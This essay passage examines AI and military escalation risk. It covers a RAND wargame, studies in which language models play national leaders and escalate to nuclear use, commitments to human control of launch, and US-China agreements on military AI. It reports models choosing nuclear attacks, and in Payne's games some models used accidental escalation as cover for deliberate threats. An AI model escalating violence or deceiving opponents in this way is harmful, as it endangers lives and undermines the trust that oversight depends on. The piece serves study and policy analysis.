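- A Chinese AI system sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
- China then used AI, drones and submarines to stop Japanese shipping, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
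- Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down uncrewed ones.
- Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
- China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said that they would next have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

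RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. Players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, in effect using the loss of human control as a threat. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

The game also supports the concern that uncrewed forces make fighting seem less risky. China's players may have considered attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft low-risk because nobody died, but their opponents responded by killing a crew. RAND thought escalation was less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and that the most dangerous arrangement was machines deciding and people fighting, which it saw mainly on the Chinese side. But the more cautious American and Japanese approach also let China decide when to escalate,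 which is a military reason not to adopt it.

This was one game, and different players might have made different moves. People also appear to have made the decision to sink the submarine, the deadliest in the game up to that point. The AI contributed by producing a confusing blockade, and the uncrewed ships contributed by making attacks seem low-stakes.

### Language models as national leaders

More recent simulations let AI models make all the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of eight fictional countries over 14 turns. In each simulation, a single model controlled all eight. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three non-message actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues ran ten simulations for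 each of five models in each of three scenarios, and scored actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant fall in escalation later. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. It made an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation, about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear attack for about 7% of its actions, and once explained the choice by writing "We have it! Let's use it."

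In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three models that are now mainly of historical interest, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games between two invented nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice.

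At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a full strategic attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely worked as deterrents, since opponents de-escalated afterwards only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who tested the model only without deadlines would have badly overestimated its restraint.

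Payne's games also included accidents, in which a nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming a more severe one, and only the side that took the action knew this was unintended. At 10% per action, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Three sides reached all-out nuclear war, one played by Gemini and two by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose it deliberately. Payne's main text attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to accidents that worsened an already extreme choice, though some of the footnotes describe them as the model's own decisions.

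*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest of these tests, is less alarming. It gave 151 scenarios written by experts to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Varying the countries and wording, and running each question five times, produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, models advised a real nuclear-armed state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

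The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Random choice among the five options would give 40%. Most of these answers were threats, and no model recommended a nuclear attack more than 1.9% of the time. But the advice varied between runs, with all five giving the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

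The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, and a 1.9% chance of nuclear use at each turn would produce at least one use in about a quarter of such games. Earlier moves also raised the stakes of later ones in Payne's games, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions.

#### What a simulation can show

These studies can show that a model is capable of a dangerous choice and which changes in a scenario make that choice more common, but they can't give the probability of a war. The models played under invented rules that could reward aggression. In Payne's games, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, so some models may simply have been playing to win. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions or further training could have made their models more or less aggressive.

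Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included a human comparison group, so it is also unclear how people would have behaved under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame of a US-China crisis, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, which may behave differently.

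As Payne notes, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The results bear more directly on models that advise leaders or write lists of options. Because the answers were unstable, an official could ask a model the same question several times, with the options in a different order each time. If it recommends a blockade twice and a missile strike three times, its advice should carry little weight.

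### Human control of nuclear launch

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

The commitment is relatively easy to make, because leaders have little desire to give up this decision. It also adds little delay, since even a short missile warning leaves minutes rather than seconds. But some strategists see an advantage in automation. Payne cites a 2025 experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggests a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because leaders then have less opportunity to change their minds. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system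 called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, it would have passed the launch decision to officers in a bunker rather than launching by itself.

A promise to keep humans in control of launch also doesn't cover the steps that come before it. RAND (2020) observed that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. If software reports the attack, estimates the losses from waiting and ranks the possible responses, a president's approval could mean as little as a hurried targeting officer's.

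Governments could extend the promise to these earlier steps. For example, they could require that a person report what each type of sensor shows directly to the president, and that the list of options always include waiting. Governments could still use AI to detect missiles under both rules.

### Keeping forces apart and retaliation out of software

Most crises begin with conventional forces, and simple rules can prevent contact between them. In 1972, after many dangerous encounters at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. The drone unit's ban on strikes within five kilometres of the border also helps prevent contact, because a drone that drifts three kilometres off course is still on its own side.

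Distance also gives people time to react. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes almost three minutes to cross five kilometres, which may be long enough for an officer to notice the error and call the neighbouring army. The rule has a military disadvantage, since enemy trucks will be safer near the border.

A second rule could limit what software does after an attack. A ship's gun could fire automatically at an incoming missile, but firing at the ship or base that launched it would require a human order. Automatic defence would then stop the missile without starting a new attack. In the drone example, this rule would remove automatic replies altogether, so it would no longer matter whether each reply was larger or smaller than the last.

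Commanders may object that an enemy who knows about this rule can fire first and expect a delay before any reply. The objection is serious if the first attack could destroy most of the defender's weapons, but much weaker if the defender could still hit back an hour later, because an attacker who is sure of retaliation gains little from a short delay. Other governments also cannot check whether the software contains the rule, for the same reasons they cannot see who decides on a strike. A government might still adopt the rule alone, because it would reduce the risk that its own software will start a war.

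### Hotlines and proof of an accident

When an error causes an attack, the government responsible needs a quick way to explain it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline could help the drone unit's government in the hours after the truck burned, though it is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts two minutes.

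A crisis communication channel also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. Governments sometimes use silence to express anger, which makes a channel least reliable in the crisis it was meant for. It might help if governments agreed in advance that certain messages would always receive a reply, especially if officers could handle them without permission from political leaders.

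Convincing an opponent that an attack was an accident is harder, because any government that attacks on purpose has a reason to claim the same. In Payne's games, a model whose action had escalated by accident sometimes treated the accident as useful cover for a deliberate threat. An opponent would therefore be right to doubt a simple apology.

A government can make its explanation more convincing by doing something an attacker would avoid. It could ground every drone of the same type for a week, hand over the sensor records and pay for the damage. Grounding the drones is probably the most persuasive, because the other side can observe it and it would weaken a real offensive. But it would also badly hamper an army already at war with someone else. Governments could use an incident channel to agree in advance what evidence each side will provide, so that officials do not have to invent a procedure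 while people are calling for revenge.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. The statement was a shared policy, not a treaty, and it did not cover conventional weapons or AI that advises leaders.

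Trump and Xi went further on communication at their Washington summit in September 2026, agreeing to create a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The American written record is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

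The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He worded it once as "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and once as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

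The first version could forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at a missile. The second would allow that, and would also allow an autonomous drone to choose which trucks to attack if a person had ordered the wider operation. Neither version defines "involved" or "major". Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

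| Date | What the governments said | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries of the meeting |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, faster work on military crisis communications, and a dialogue on AI | Announcements after the summit, including the White House fact sheet |
| November 2026 | By Bessent's account, people must be involved in military decisions made with AI, or at least in major operations | No published text of the agreement Bessent described |

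Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contained that agreement. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The incident channel could be the most useful of these steps, because it can work without either side revealing its software. Its usefulness depends on details that neither government has published, such as who answers, how quickly, and whether a mistaken drone attack counts as an "AI-related incident". The statements about human control are weaker protection, but a general who proposed automatic retaliation would have to explain why it was consistent with what the president had said.

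### Are people the brake?

All of these safeguards assume that a person is more likely than a machine to stop a war. Petrov's case and Trump's 2019 decision support this assumption. The security scholar James Johnson argues that replacing human critical thinking, empathy and intuition with AI tools in strategic decisions will be fundamentally destabilising. A leader can imagine the other side's fear and offer a way out. In Payne's games, the models often described their opponents' fears accurately but escalated anyway.

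But people misread crises too. The Vincennes crew mistook an airliner climbing away from an airport for an attacking fighter. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under American harassment reportedly wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Accounts of the incident differ. If this one is right, it is a reason to require several people to agree, although that adds little protection if they all trust the same screen.

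The historical record is also biased in favour of human judgement. As Payne notes, the world has had only about 80 years of nuclear crises, and people can study only the ones that ended without nuclear war. Those crises may have ended that way because restraint was reliable or because several leaders were lucky.

Leaders also start wars on purpose, as Russia's did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and America's and its allies' did when they invaded Iraq in 2003, partly because of wrong intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Human control of every missile would not have prevented either invasion. Better AI might have shown leaders that the evidence on Iraq was weak, if they had been willing to listen, but it could equally have helped them make a more persuasive case for the war they wanted.

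Governments can let either a person or a machine stop an attack but require a person to start one. Under this rule, software that detected the airliner climbing could have blocked or delayed the Vincennes's missile, and software that reported five incoming missiles in 1983 could not have launched anything. The rule makes mistaken attacks less likely but missed or late responses more likely. That added risk is usually worth accepting for a nuclear strike or an attack across a border, but it may not be for a ship with 14 seconds to stop a missile.
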